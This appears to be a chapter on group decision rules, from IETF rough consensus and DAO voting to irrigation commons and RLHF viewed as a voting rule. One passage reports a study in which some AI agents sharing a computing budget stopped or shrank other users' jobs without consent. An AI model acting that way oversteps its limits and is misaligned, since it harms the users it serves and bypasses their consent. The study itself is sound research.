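The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, tries to make decisions without counting votes. This is partly because anyone can take part and it has no formal members, so it has no list of eligible voters. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) describes the IETF's alternative, called rough consensus.

The chair of a working group looks for objections instead of support. Asking "Is everyone OK with choice A?" invites complaints from people who would merely prefer something else. Asking whether anyone can't live with choice A, and why, brings out the serious problems. The group has to address each objection but doesn't have to accommodate it. If the group has honestly considered a problem and decided that fixing it isn't worthwhile, the chair can declare rough consensus over the objection, and the objector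 can appeal.

The number of people on each side therefore matters much less than it does under any approval threshold. Suppose 100 people support a new protocol, and five object that it will congest the network and has no way to slow down when that happens. If nobody answers the objection, there is no consensus. In another of Resnick's examples, a small group of experts has considered one member's objection and rejected it for good reasons. He recruits 100 people, mostly colleagues from his company, to post messages supporting him. The chair asks them for new information and gets no reply, so the decision stands. Recruiting extra people or inventing false names can overturn a vote, but it shouldn't affect this procedure.

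At IETF meetings, the chair sometimes asks people to hum for or against an option. This shows roughly where the room stands and which objections to discuss first, without suggesting an exact count as a show of hands would. But Resnick warns that many participants have begun to treat humming as an anonymous vote, and that the IETF quite often lets a majority win without considering the minority's concerns.

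He also rejects the kind of bargain that works well in negotiation. If two engineers each drop a valid objection to the other's design, the standard ends up with two faults. When the farmers trade August water for June water, both sides are better off and nothing is left unsolved. Rough consensus suits problems that have better and worse answers, where people can resolve an objection with a good argument. A farmer who objects that a plan will kill his orchard may be right, and the board may still have to choose that plan because every other plan hurts someone else more. Under rough consensus, the chair would then decide whose loss matters most, with no threshold to limit her power. The board could use rough consensus to decide whether the dam leaks, and vote on how to divide the water.

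## Turnout, compliance and exit in self-governed groups

A governance protocol can't make people vote, obey the result or stay in the group. Blockchain organizations are useful for studying voting because they publish their ballots. Communities of farmers who share irrigation water are better for studying compliance, since some have kept their rules working for centuries.

### One token, one vote

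A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that manages money or software through programs on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. Members hold tokens, and each token usually carries one vote. If members vote on the blockchain, a program can carry out the decision automatically. Most DAOs instead vote on cheaper outside websites such as Snapshot, and trusted members then carry out the result.

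Suppose the reservoir had 1,000 tradable water shares instead of nine seats, with one vote per share. A grower with 90 shares would have 9 per cent of the votes. But if shareholders voted only 150 shares, including his 90, he would decide the outcome alone. Unlike board seats, shares can be bought, so a rival could respond by buying 100.

Giving people votes in proportion to their tokens makes some sense if tokens measure what people have at stake. But it gives no votes to people who depend on the organization without owning tokens, as the fishing village depends on the reservoir.

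Token holders who don't want to follow every proposal can delegate their votes. A delegate may own few tokens and still control a large share of the votes.

### Who takes part

In *Systematizing DAO Governance*, Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) measured participation in 54 DAOs as of 5 October 2026. In the median DAO, people voted with about 4.3 per cent of all tokens, so just over 2 per cent was enough for a majority. The largest delegate typically held about 42 per cent of the delegated votes, and the ten largest held about 98 per cent.

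A quorum is meant to prevent a few people from deciding for everyone. But in 24 of the 38 DAOs where Madhwal and colleagues could make the calculation, the largest delegate had enough votes to meet the quorum alone. Other holders could still turn up and vote against that delegate, so meeting the quorum didn't guarantee that a proposal would pass. The figures also count accounts, and one person may control several, so control could be more concentrated than it looks.

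Insiders are often among the largest voters. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025), in *Slaying the Dragon*, cite an analysis of 872 DAOs which found that, on average, founders, developers and other contributors had enough votes to decide alone in 7.54 per cent of them. They also cite evidence that people who manage proposals earn unusually high returns by trading the tokens, which gives them an interest that other holders don't share.

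Some of the low turnout comes from rules that DAOs adopted for good reasons. In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined 48 large DAOs. Of these, 36 require holders to register their tokens before voting, which can stop the organization's own treasury from voting. In 32 of the 36, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens. In 15 DAOs, holders also have to lock up their tokens for a time, which favours people who plan to stay but discourages anyone who might need to sell.

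The 4.3 per cent figure makes turnout look lower than it is, because it measures votes as a share of all tokens, including those in treasuries. At Uniswap, a large cryptocurrency exchange, the treasury holds about 37 per cent of the supply. But even if half of a DAO's tokens couldn't be used to vote, a turnout of 4.3 per cent of the supply would be only 8.6 per cent of the tokens that could.

### Is low turnout sensible?

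People who know little about a decision may do better to abstain. Suppose three members of a group want to know whether their dam leaks. One is an engineer who is always right, and the other two can only guess. If all three vote, the majority is wrong whenever both guessers are wrong, which happens 25 per cent of the time. If the guessers abstain, the group is always right. The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer called this the swing voter's curse in 1996.

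The argument works for the dam because all three members want the same answer. It's much weaker when a DAO votes on its developers' pay and the developers are the best-informed voters.

Delegation can explain the small number of voters, but not the small share of tokens voted. Madhwal and colleagues count delegated tokens in the turnout when the delegate votes, so if most holders had delegated to someone active, turnout would be high even with ten voters.

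Holders who do delegate may not choose well. In *Fairness in Token Delegation*, Messias and Ide (2025) used language models to identify the priorities that people expressed in 14 DAO forums, and found that these often didn't match the behaviour of their delegates. Messias and Ide partly blame Tally, a popular website for choosing delegates, which lets people sort candidates by how many votes they already have but offers little help in finding one who shares their views. Forum posts are an imperfect guide to what people want, and most holders never write any. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that delegates with many votes got them by representing people well.

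Abstaining may be reasonable for each small holder, who has almost no chance of changing the result. But when thousands abstain, anyone who wants to take over the organization needs fewer votes.

### The proposer's advantage

Those who do vote usually approve what the proposer wants. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, studied 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes on Snapshot from 2020 to 2023. They compared options within a ballot by three features:

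| Feature of the option | Difference in its share of the votes |
|---|---|
| The proposal's author voted for it | +58.8 points |
| Its wording expressed approval | +27.1 points |
| It came first in the list | +7.7 points |

Snapshot normally displays the proposal author's vote and the running total while voting is open, so later voters may follow the author or the crowd. Authors also vote with their own tokens. Where the researchers could separate those tokens from everyone else's, removing them reduced the advantage from 45.6 points to 29.7, so about two-thirds of it came from other voters.

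These numbers don't prove that an author's vote changes anyone's mind. Authors often test an idea in a forum and put it to a vote only when they expect it to pass. They also choose the order of the options and may list the popular one first. The advantage of approving wording falls to 7.7 points among proposals whose author voted, which suggests that much of it is due to the author rather than the wording. Studies of elections that randomly assign ballot positions give better evidence that order matters, especially when voters know little about the candidates.

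A DAO could hide the running total until voting closes and shuffle the options for each voter. Both changes take little effort and would reduce the proposer's influence without taking away anyone's right to propose.

### Borrowed votes

In April 2022 an attacker took over Beanstalk, a DAO behind a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar. Its rules let a two-thirds majority carry out an emergency proposal immediately once it had been public for a day. The attacker posted a proposal to hand over Beanstalk's funds. The next day, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion, used it to get more than two-thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, took the money and repaid the loan.

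The whole attack on Beanstalk took place in one blockchain transaction, using a flash loan. Such a loan needs no security because the transaction is cancelled unless the borrower repays the loan within it. The attacker could therefore control Beanstalk for a moment without risking the price of a controlling stake. The 2025 review by Balietti and colleagues puts the theft at $182 million.

Beanstalk had a delay, but it came before the attacker had any votes. Counting only the tokens people held before voting opened works better, because a loan taken out during the vote then adds no votes. A wait between approval and execution, like the 14 days in the reservoir board's protocol, also works better because it gives members time to react. When Beanstalk reopened later in 2022, a group of keyholders had to approve changes before they took effect.

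Madhwal and colleagues point out that a waiting period can stop a bad decision only if someone has the power to cancel it. Waiting also slows repairs. In 2021 Compound, a lending service, approved an upgrade that gave away tokens by mistake, and the correction had to go through the same slow process. Some DAOs let a small committee pause the system in an emergency. Aave, another lender, did this in 2023 after someone found a security flaw, and used ordinary votes to manage the recovery. Such a committee is a new centre of power, so its authority should be narrow and temporary.

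None of these protections stops someone who buys votes and keeps them. In 2024 a large investor known as Humpy collected Compound tokens in several accounts and passed a proposal to move part of Compound's reserves to a vault that Humpy controlled. Many members called it an attack, although Humpy had followed the voting rules.

### A quorum nobody could meet

Abracadabra, the DAO behind the digital currency Magic Internet Money, voted to close in October 2026. White reports in *Abracadabra proposes winding down after string of hacks* that a June vote with very few participants had put a new group in charge. The closure plan offered holders of the currency about four cents on the dollar.

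A first proposal to Abracadabra's DAO in September drew just over 100 million votes, below the quorum of 3 billion. The second proposal was the same except that it lowered the quorum to 300 million. *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) reports that 300 million tokens cost about $26,000.

Two accounts voted. The proposal's author cast 100 million votes, having bought nearly all of the tokens behind them with money that came largely from an account labelled as the currency's treasury. The treasury account cast the other 296 million votes, without which the proposal would have missed even the new quorum. A company can't vote with shares it holds in itself, and this case is a good argument for applying the same rule to DAOs.

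The old quorum of 3 billion tokens wasn't a reasonable safeguard either, because no vote could have reached it. According to the proposal, only just over 1 billion tokens existed. The DAO couldn't properly close or change its quorum, and the people who could have corrected the number on Snapshot had left and weren't answering messages. Snapshot still lists the proposal as rejected.

Abracadabra could get out of its deadlock only if somebody broke the rules. But the new managers set the quorum and also supplied the votes to meet it, so meeting it was no evidence of what other holders wanted. A quorum set as a percentage of the tokens entitled to vote would have avoided the deadlock. Other DAOs may face the same problem. In 11 of the 54 that Madhwal and colleagues studied, the quorum is higher than the total number of votes that holders have delegated so far.

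Cardano, a blockchain whose holders vote through delegates, avoids a separate quorum by counting unused votes as votes against. DRepTalk's *Ikigai's ₳103,000 reimbursement goes unpaid for the third time* describes a request for money in autumn 2026 that 129 delegates supported and five opposed. Supporters held about 98 per cent of the voting power cast for or against the request, but only 65.2 per cent once unused votes were counted, so it fell short of the 67 per cent it needed. Two of the eight largest delegates hadn't voted. Cardano's rule stops a small group of enthusiasts from spending the treasury's money, but it also means that delegates can block a payment unintentionally by forgetting to vote.

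### Why obey a rule?

A blockchain program can carry out a decision whether the losers like it or not. A reservoir board has no such program, and a farmer with a spade can take extra water at night. Suppose two farmers share a canal, and each season both choose whether to keep to their quotas. One farmer's payoffs are:

| | Neighbour keeps to the quota | Neighbour takes extra |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the quota | 3 | 0 |
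| Takes extra | 5 | 1 |

In a single season, each farmer gets more by taking extra, whatever the neighbour does. Both therefore take extra and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each.

Now suppose they expect to share the canal for years, and each will keep to the quota until the other breaks it, then take extra forever. A farmer who cheats gets 5 this season and 1 in every later season, instead of 3 every time. As in Rubinstein's bargaining game, each season of delay multiplies a payoff by a discount factor d. Obeying is at least as good as cheating if:

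3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both choices are worth 6.

The discount factor also reflects the chance that the relationship will continue. A farmer who values next season at 80 per cent of this one would normally obey. But if he has a 40 per cent chance of selling up before then, his effective discount factor is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and cheating becomes slightly better than obeying.

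Whether a farmer obeys also depends on how likely he thinks he is to be caught. If his neighbour discovers a theft of water with probability q, the farmer's patience, d, must be at least 1/(1 + q) for him to obey. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, d must be at least 0.67, and with a 25 per cent chance it must be at least 0.8. A water meter makes theft easier to detect, so it can lead a less patient farmer to obey.

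Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that people will obey. If each farmer expects the other to take extra, the best reply is still to take extra every season. The punishment is also so harsh that a mistake can end the agreement. If a faulty meter has a 5 per cent chance of triggering it each season, the agreement will last only 20 seasons on average. On a canal with 50 farmers, draining the canal to punish one thief would also hurt the other 49.

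### Ostrom's design principles

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom looked for better arrangements in places where people had managed to share pastures, forests, fisheries and canals for a long time. Many economists had expected such resources to be ruined unless the state took them over or someone divided them into private property. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared lasting institutions with failed ones and identified eight principles that the lasting ones tended to follow:

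1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules fit local conditions, and what people receive is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most people who have to follow the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors answer to the users, or are users themselves.
5. Punishments start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
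7. The government lets them organize.
8. In large systems, small local groups work within larger ones.

Several of these principles address weaknesses in the two-farmer agreement. A small fine for a first offence lets cooperation continue after a mistake, and only the offender pays it. Well-designed rules can also make monitoring take almost no extra effort. When farmers take turns at a canal gate, the next in line has good reason to arrive on time and make sure the farmer before them stops.

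The principles also help explain what went wrong at Abracadabra. DAOs publish every vote and payment, so monitoring is excellent. But anyone can buy a vote, the people with the most to lose may not have one, and often nobody can punish an offender. At Abracadabra, other people could watch money leave the treasury but could not stop it.

In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of shared resources and found Elinor Ostrom's eight design principles well supported. The principles are best read as a list of problems a group has to solve. A board that copied all eight into its charter could still fail if its fines were too low or its monitors took bribes.

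### Irrigation in Nepal

In Nepal, farmers run some irrigation systems themselves and a government agency runs others. Ostrom and her colleagues gathered data on more than a hundred of these systems. The farmers' systems were generally better at getting water to fields at the far end of the canal and produced more crops, although the agency's systems often had more modern engineering.

This comparison was observational, and the farmers' systems tended to be smaller, which makes it easier for members to watch one another. Groups that had fallen apart also left no working canal to study, so self-government looks more successful than it is.

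Size less easily explains a 1993 finding by Ostrom and the economist Roy Gardner that permanent concrete headworks, the structures that divert a river into a canal, were associated with a less equal division of water. Simple headworks of stone and brushwood wash away and take a lot of labour to rebuild. Farmers near the river therefore need help from those at the far end of the canal, who can refuse to work if they don't get water. Concrete headworks remove the need for that labour, which leaves the farmers at the far end with little to bargain with. A donor who pays for better engineering can therefore leave the weakest farmers worse off unless the new arrangement gives them some other influence.

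### One agent each, or one for everybody

People increasingly use AI agents to claim their part of a shared resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether groups do better when each person has a separate agent or when one agent serves everyone. In its 77 scenarios, simulated users shared a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. They couldn't all get everything they wanted, but useful compromises existed.

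Separate agents did worse in all four settings, even when they could message each other. The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models. The first two rows show percentages of the best achievable value, and the third shows the percentage of urgent patients seen on time without another patient losing an appointment altogether.

| | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent |
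|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Software queue | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic | 71 | 84 | 65 | 74 |

In the group orders and bookings, one user asked for something specific, such as paying more than an equal share so others could pay less. A single agent honoured this request about twice as often.

Many agents in the computing task did nothing, and this was a bigger problem than greed. With Sonnet 5, 66 per cent of agents took at least one action in groups of four, but only 10 per cent did in groups of sixteen. Those that did act often failed to put the most valuable work first.

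Some agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. Agents built on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models did so about four to seven times per run, Sonnet 5 agents about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never. Groups usually scored higher when this happened, presumably because it freed the budget for better uses, but the users who lost their jobs' results might not care about the group's score.

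Paliskara and colleagues found that the right remedy depended on the task. When they added a leader to the computing teams and told it to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than a single shared agent. In the software queue, Opus 5 agents did as well without a leader if they knew the official order of priority. A leader made little difference in the group orders, where agents often paid before reading their messages. Blocking payment until an agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of failed runs with Opus 5, compared with 46 per cent for trying again.

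The single agent received everyone's requests directly and belonged to no particular user, advantages that a real one might lack. If the town supplied the agent that divided the reservoir's water, the farmers would want their own, even if that lowered the total. The separate agents also wouldn't deal with each other again, so they couldn't build a reputation or punish cheating later. The study supports giving separate agents clear priorities and working communication more strongly than it supports handing everything to one machine.

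### Leaving

A member who can't win a vote may still be able to leave. In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman called these two responses voice and exit. There is a famous example of both on Ethereum, the blockchain that most DAOs use.

In 2016 an investment fund called The DAO raised about $150 million on Ethereum. In June an attacker exploited a flaw in its code and moved out roughly a third of the money. The fund's rules delayed withdrawals by about a month, which gave people time to argue over whether to change Ethereum's records and return the money. Opponents held that a blockchain is worthless if people can rewrite it whenever they dislike the result. In an informal poll, 87 per cent of the votes favoured the change, but the voters held only about 5 per cent of the coins.

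Nobody could force the losers to accept the result, because each user decides which version of the software to run. In July most people adopted the changed record, but a minority kept the old one, now called Ethereum Classic. Everyone who had owned coins before the split then owned the same number on both sides.

The threat of such a split limits what a majority can do. Suppose the town gets 7 points a year from the shared reservoir and could get 5 from another supplier, but switching would use up the equivalent of 1 of those points a year. The town will stay as long as it gets at least 4, so the other groups can take up to 3 points from it. If switching used up all 5, they could take all 7. The threat also works only if the others would be worse off without the town, for instance because it pays for much of the dam's upkeep.

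Some DAOs let members who dislike a decision leave with their share of the treasury before it takes effect. This protects a minority better than selling their tokens would, because the decision may already have lowered the price. But it can also attract people who only want the cash. In 2023, holders of more than half the tokens in Nouns DAO left with about $27 million, and some of them had bought their tokens cheaply for that purpose.

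Ethereum's minority could leave with a complete copy of the system, although its coins were worth much less than the majority's. People who share a reservoir can't copy it, and leaving may not be practical either, because a farmer can't move his orchard and a poor household may be unable to afford a well. The people who can leave most easily are often the richest, so the majority has more reason to please them than to please poorer members, who need more protection.

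Leaving can also make the decision worse for those who leave. If the river trust walked out in protest in the first dry year, the farmers would gain the majority they need for plan A, the trust's last choice. The trust would have given up its seats, but the decision would still affect the river below the dam.

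## Training one AI system on many people's judgments

A chatbot's developer has to choose one set of default behaviours for all its users, though anyone who dislikes them can switch to another chatbot. Developers make much of this choice by training the system on people's judgments. When those people disagree, the training procedure has to settle the disagreement, so it works as a voting rule even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

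The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. People called annotators read a prompt and two possible answers, and pick the better answer.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices.
3. The developer trains the language model to give answers with higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

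In the standard version, called the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a random annotator prefers one answer to another is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), where t is the first answer's score minus the second's. The chance is 50 per cent if the scores are equal, 73 per cent if the first answer leads by 1, and 88 per cent if it leads by 2.

The third step can magnify a small lead. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer one answer, its score is about 0.4 higher than the other's. Suppose the language model originally gave both answers equally often. With weak training it may give the more popular answer 60 per cent of the time, but with training five times as strong it would do so 88 per cent of the time.

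Halpern and colleagues point out that this method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as errors about a single right answer. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but less so for questions like who should get water in a dry year.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose the reservoir board trains an assistant to answer residents' questions about the drought. Three possible answers recommend plans A, B and C respectively, and the nine members compare the answers according to their first-year rankings.

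| Answer | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 5 | – | 3 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 6 | – | 11 |

The totals are the Borda scores from the earlier count. The reward model ranks the answers in the same order if it has enough data on every pair, sees each pair equally often and can give each answer any score. The proof has three steps:

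1. If an answer wins more often than its score predicts, a higher score would fit the data better. If it wins less often, a lower score would. At the best fit, each answer's predicted total therefore equals its actual total.
2. All the answers face the same competitors, if we count an answer's comparison with itself as a tie. A higher score therefore always means a higher predicted total.
3. The answer with the most votes in total must then have the highest score.

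For the board, the best fit gives A and B the same score and C a score about 0.45 higher. These scores predict that C will get 5.5 votes against each rival, which adds up to its actual total of 11. They also predict a tie between A and B, although B actually wins five to four.

Halpern and colleagues trace the first step of the proof to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. The same argument works if some answers appear in the comparisons more often than others, but wins against the common answers then count for more.

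Many developers collect several judgments on each pair, then train only on the majority's choice and discard the rest as noise. They may not realize that this changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, under which an answer's total depends on how many rivals it beats instead of how many votes it gets. On the board, C beats two rivals, B beats one and A beats none, so B now ranks above A. With the second year's majority cycle, each plan beats one other and all three tie, whereas the Borda count puts A and B ahead of C.

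### Near-copies

The Borda count's sensitivity to near-copies matters more for language models than for most elections. Suppose 100 annotators compare answers X and Y, and 60 prefer X. The developer then adds Y′, a slightly clumsier wording of Y. The 60 who prefer X rank the answers X, Y, Y′, and the other 40 rank them Y, Y′, X.

| Answer | Votes against X | Votes against Y | Votes against Y′ | Total |
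|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Y | 40 | – | 100 | 140 |
| Y′ | 40 | 0 | – | 40 |

Y now wins by 140 to 120, although 60 people still prefer X to Y. X's score in the fitted reward model falls from about 0.4 above Y's to about 0.3 below it. Deciding each pair by majority first would keep X ahead, because a majority prefers X to each version of Y.

Language models often produce near-copies of the same answer because they tend to express a few ideas in many wordings. The number of versions of an idea in the data depends largely on how the developer sampled and filtered the answers.

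Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others, which gives less weight to an answer when many others are similar to it. Suppose a genuinely different answer, Z, replaces Y′ in the rankings, and Y still leads X by 140 to 120. The developer then adds three rewordings of X, and people who compare two versions of X split evenly. Each rewording adds 50 votes to X's total and 40 to Y's, so X overtakes Y by 270 to 260. Under the remedy, the four versions of X share the weight that X had alone, and Y stays ahead.

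The weighting guarantees that near-copies can't change the scores much, but only if people split almost evenly between answers that are almost the same. The guarantee doesn't cover Y and Y′, since all 100 annotators prefer Y to Y′. If X has half the weight and Y and Y′ have a quarter each, Y still wins narrowly. The developer also has to decide which answers count as close. A program that measures distance between texts may calculate a very small distance between two answers that differ only by the word "not".

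### Reversing a unanimous preference

A trained reward model can rank an answer above one that everybody prefers, which the Borda count never does. This can happen because the model calculates scores from features of the text, so it can't score each answer independently of the others. Using features also lets it score answers that nobody has compared.

Suppose 100 annotators see a correct answer of 100 words, the same answer with ten more words that introduce a mistake, and a more detailed answer of 200 words. Ninety rank the detailed answer first and ten rank it last, but all 100 prefer the correct short answer to the one with the mistake. If the reward model could score answers only by length, training on these rankings would make it score longer answers higher, so the answer with the mistake would score higher than the correct short one.

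Real reward models use far more features, but they still have to fit every comparison with one set of parameters. Comparisons with many votes or large differences can dominate the fit, and the model may reverse a preference that is unanimous but less prominent. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this can happen when scores are weighted sums of fixed features, and Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to more flexible models. The proofs don't establish how often it happens. Still, respecting unanimity is one of the least controversial of Arrow's conditions, and it was also a premise of Harsanyi's theorem.

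### What comparisons leave out

An annotator's choice between two answers doesn't show how much the choice matters to them. Suppose 60 annotators value X at 0.6 and Y at 0.5, while the other 40 value X at 0 and Y at 1. The values add up to 36 for X and 70 for Y. The comparisons show only that X won by 60 to 40, as they would if everyone cared equally.

People's inconsistency gives a little information about how strong their preferences are, because they pick the answer they prefer more reliably when they value it much more than the other. Researchers describe this reliability with a number, η. If η is 10, someone whose values for two answers differ by 0.1 picks the better one 73 per cent of the time. If η is 50, they pick it over 99 per cent of the time, and choices that matter slightly look almost the same as choices that matter greatly.

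Gölz and colleagues, whose results Halpern and colleagues present, calculated how much welfare this can cost. They compared the highest total utility that any policy could achieve with what a training method achieves, in the worst case that fits the data. When η is large, the ratios are:

| Method | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|
| Borda winner (standard training without the drift penalty) | At least about η, and at most a constant times η² |
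| Maximal lottery | At most about η/2 |
| Any method that uses one comparison per person | At least about η/2 |

Therefore, no method of this kind can do much better in the worst case than a maximal lottery, which picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no single option beats the lottery's pick on average. Even so, if η is 50, the lottery could deliver as little as about one twenty-fifth of the possible welfare, and the standard method one-fiftieth or less. These figures are for populations constructed to make a method fail, so they aren't estimates of how much welfare a typical chatbot loses.

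Collecting more information from each annotator may help more than changing the rule for combining their judgments. If each person makes only one comparison, a developer can't distinguish an indifferent group from one split between two camps with strong opposing preferences. With two comparisons per person, and under fairly mild assumptions, the developer can work out the mix of preferences in the group and then maximize the sum of people's utilities, their product or another objective. The time people take to choose can also be evidence of how strongly they feel.

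### A lottery or several models

A developer can train towards a maximal lottery without a reward model. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model against versions of itself, rewarding answers that people would prefer to the other version's. At equilibrium, no other policy produces answers that people prefer to the model's more than half the time. In the example with X, Y and Y′, this training would ideally teach the model to always give X, because X is the Condorcet winner.

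With the board's second-year rankings, the assistant would vary its recommendation among the three plans. That might be acceptable for a question of opinion, where varied answers show users that people disagree. But it would confuse two neighbours who asked which plan to prepare for and got different answers.

Another approach is to learn several reward models. The board could have one each for the farmers, the town and the trust, weighted by their seats. The assistant could then show all three answers, combine them into one text, or let a resident choose a point of view. Some researchers fit a reward model to each user. This works well for choices such as tone and length, which don't affect anyone else, but Halpern and colleagues warn that it may narrow what people read and confirm what they already think. It can't help when the system controls something shared, such as a dam, because the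 same water can't be both released for the farmers and kept for the town.

### Training that rewards honesty

If annotators know that their labels will shape the system, some may misreport what they want. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) looks for training methods that give annotators no reason to misreport.

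They summarize a system by its impact, meaning how much of each relevant thing its decisions deliver on average compared with random choices. For a system that runs the reservoir, the relevant things might be water for farms, households and the river. They assume each person's welfare is the sum of these amounts, weighted by how much that person values each one. Finding the system with the highest total welfare is then a standard optimization problem.

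One strategyproof method settles each decision between two options separately and counts only which option each person prefers. As in a majority vote between two options, a false vote can't improve that decision for the person who casts it, and may make it worse. The argument assumes that each person's welfare adds up across decisions, so it fails when people's preferences on one decision depend on the outcome of another.

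Random dictatorship is also strategyproof here, and it doesn't require a separate model for each person. If four of nine people want one option and five want the other, a single system can choose the first option with probability 4/9. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that standard training already has the same average effect on everyone as picking a random annotator for each decision and following that person's choice.

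This result is compatible with the Borda result because the two assume different uses of the scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the system chooses between two options and picks each with the probability that the scores predict. The Borda count determines the winner when there are several answers and the developer trains the system towards the highest score. Someone who can predict other people's labels may then gain by lying, as under any Borda count.

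Methods that ignore how strongly people prefer an option can also produce very bad results. Suppose option 1 is worth 1 point more than option 2 to each of 90 people, while option 2 is worth 10 points more to each of the other ten. Option 2 has the higher total, but random dictatorship picks option 1 nine times in ten, so on average the group does worse than if it had tossed a coin. In theory the loss has no limit. It was moderate in four sets of real judgments about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems (dilemmas about whom to save in an accident), because people's disagreements didn't set a large majority with weak preferences against a small minority with strong ones.

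Wojtowicz and colleagues also propose maximizing total welfare while guaranteeing each person a minimum level, or floor. This in effect gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. They tested the idea on the judgments of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. With standard training, random dictatorship or simply maximizing total welfare, some people ended up worse off than they would have been with random answers. The floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and most of the reduction was due to a small number of people with unusual preferences. Floors also bring back a reason to lie, since people who exaggerate their losses may get extra weight.

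### Collective consent

A group may not need to agree on the best behaviour if it can agree on what is unacceptable. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study rules for this decision, which they call collective consent. Each person ranks the options and marks those they find acceptable. The rule then removes some, all or none of the options, and the group or a developer later chooses among any that remain.

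Dong and colleagues give three reasons to remove an option: too few people accept it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists. To protect minorities, they adapt the economist Hervé Moulin's idea of giving each group veto power in proportion to its size. A group with a share s of the voters can block an option if none of its members accepts it and they all prefer more than a fraction 1 − s of the options to it.

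Suppose each member of the reservoir board rejects only their last choice. In the first year, the farmers make up 4/9 of the board, so they can block a plan if they prefer more than 5/9 of the plans to it. They prefer two of the three plans to B, so they can block B. The town and the trust together make up 5/9 of the board and can block A in the same way. Only C remains. In the second year, the farmers block C, but the town and the trust now have different last choices, and each is too small to block a plan alone. The board still has to choose between A and B.

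This veto is much weaker than the one that paralysed the Polish parliament, and the board can always name the group that blocked a plan. But the veto depends on the list of options, so near-copies are a problem again. Suppose that in the second year someone adds a slightly worse version of C, which everyone ranks directly below the original. The farmers now prefer only half of the options to C and can no longer block it. The town now prefers three-quarters of the options to A and can block A on its own. Plans B and C remain instead of A and B.

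Dong and colleagues recommend a version that makes it harder for a minority to block an option that many people accept. In five datasets, including political elections and ethical judgments about AI, they found that rules that violate one of their three principles in theory also violate it in practice.

### Terms that people could accept

All of these methods start from people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is the wrong starting point. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and an annotator's comparison of answers can mix up what the annotator likes with what the annotator thinks an assistant should do. A farmer may enjoy an answer that takes his side and still think that a public information service should be neutral. The paper proposes having stakeholders negotiate standards for each role an AI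 system fills, then training each system to meet the standards for its role. A medical adviser, a debating partner and the reservoir's information service could then follow different rules.

This approach belongs to a tradition called contractualism, which judges rules by whether the people they affect could agree to them. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, suggest Nash's bargaining solution as one way to define the ideal agreement. An AI system can't assemble everyone for each decision, so it would choose among cheaper substitutes, weighing the accuracy of each against its cost:

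- It can ask real people to negotiate, which suits new and important questions.
- It can simulate the agreement they would probably reach.
- It can follow a rule that people have already agreed to, which is quick and usually good enough.

Suppose the reservoir's rules forbid releases at night, and a farmer asks for a small one to save his seedlings from frost. The system could refuse. If it had time, it could estimate whether the town would agree, perhaps because the release would barely affect the town and the farmer would return the favour in August. If many farmers began asking for night releases, the board should negotiate a new rule.

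A simulated agreement is weak because nobody has agreed to it. The town can't refuse an offer that exists only inside the program, and the program's estimate of what the town wants may be wrong. As in arbitration, Nash's solution would also preserve any injustice that shaped people's fallbacks. Both problems are less serious when the people concerned wrote the rule themselves and can change it.

### Public input into the rules

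Developers now write long descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and use them in training. Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Written rules are easier to debate than a reward model's scores, but people can disagree about them too. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution is itself the result of combining people's preferences about principles.

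In Collective Constitutional AI, an early experiment that Saffron Huang and colleagues published in 2024, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest principles for a chatbot and vote on them. The researchers turned the results into a constitution and trained an experimental model on it. Anthropic then added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

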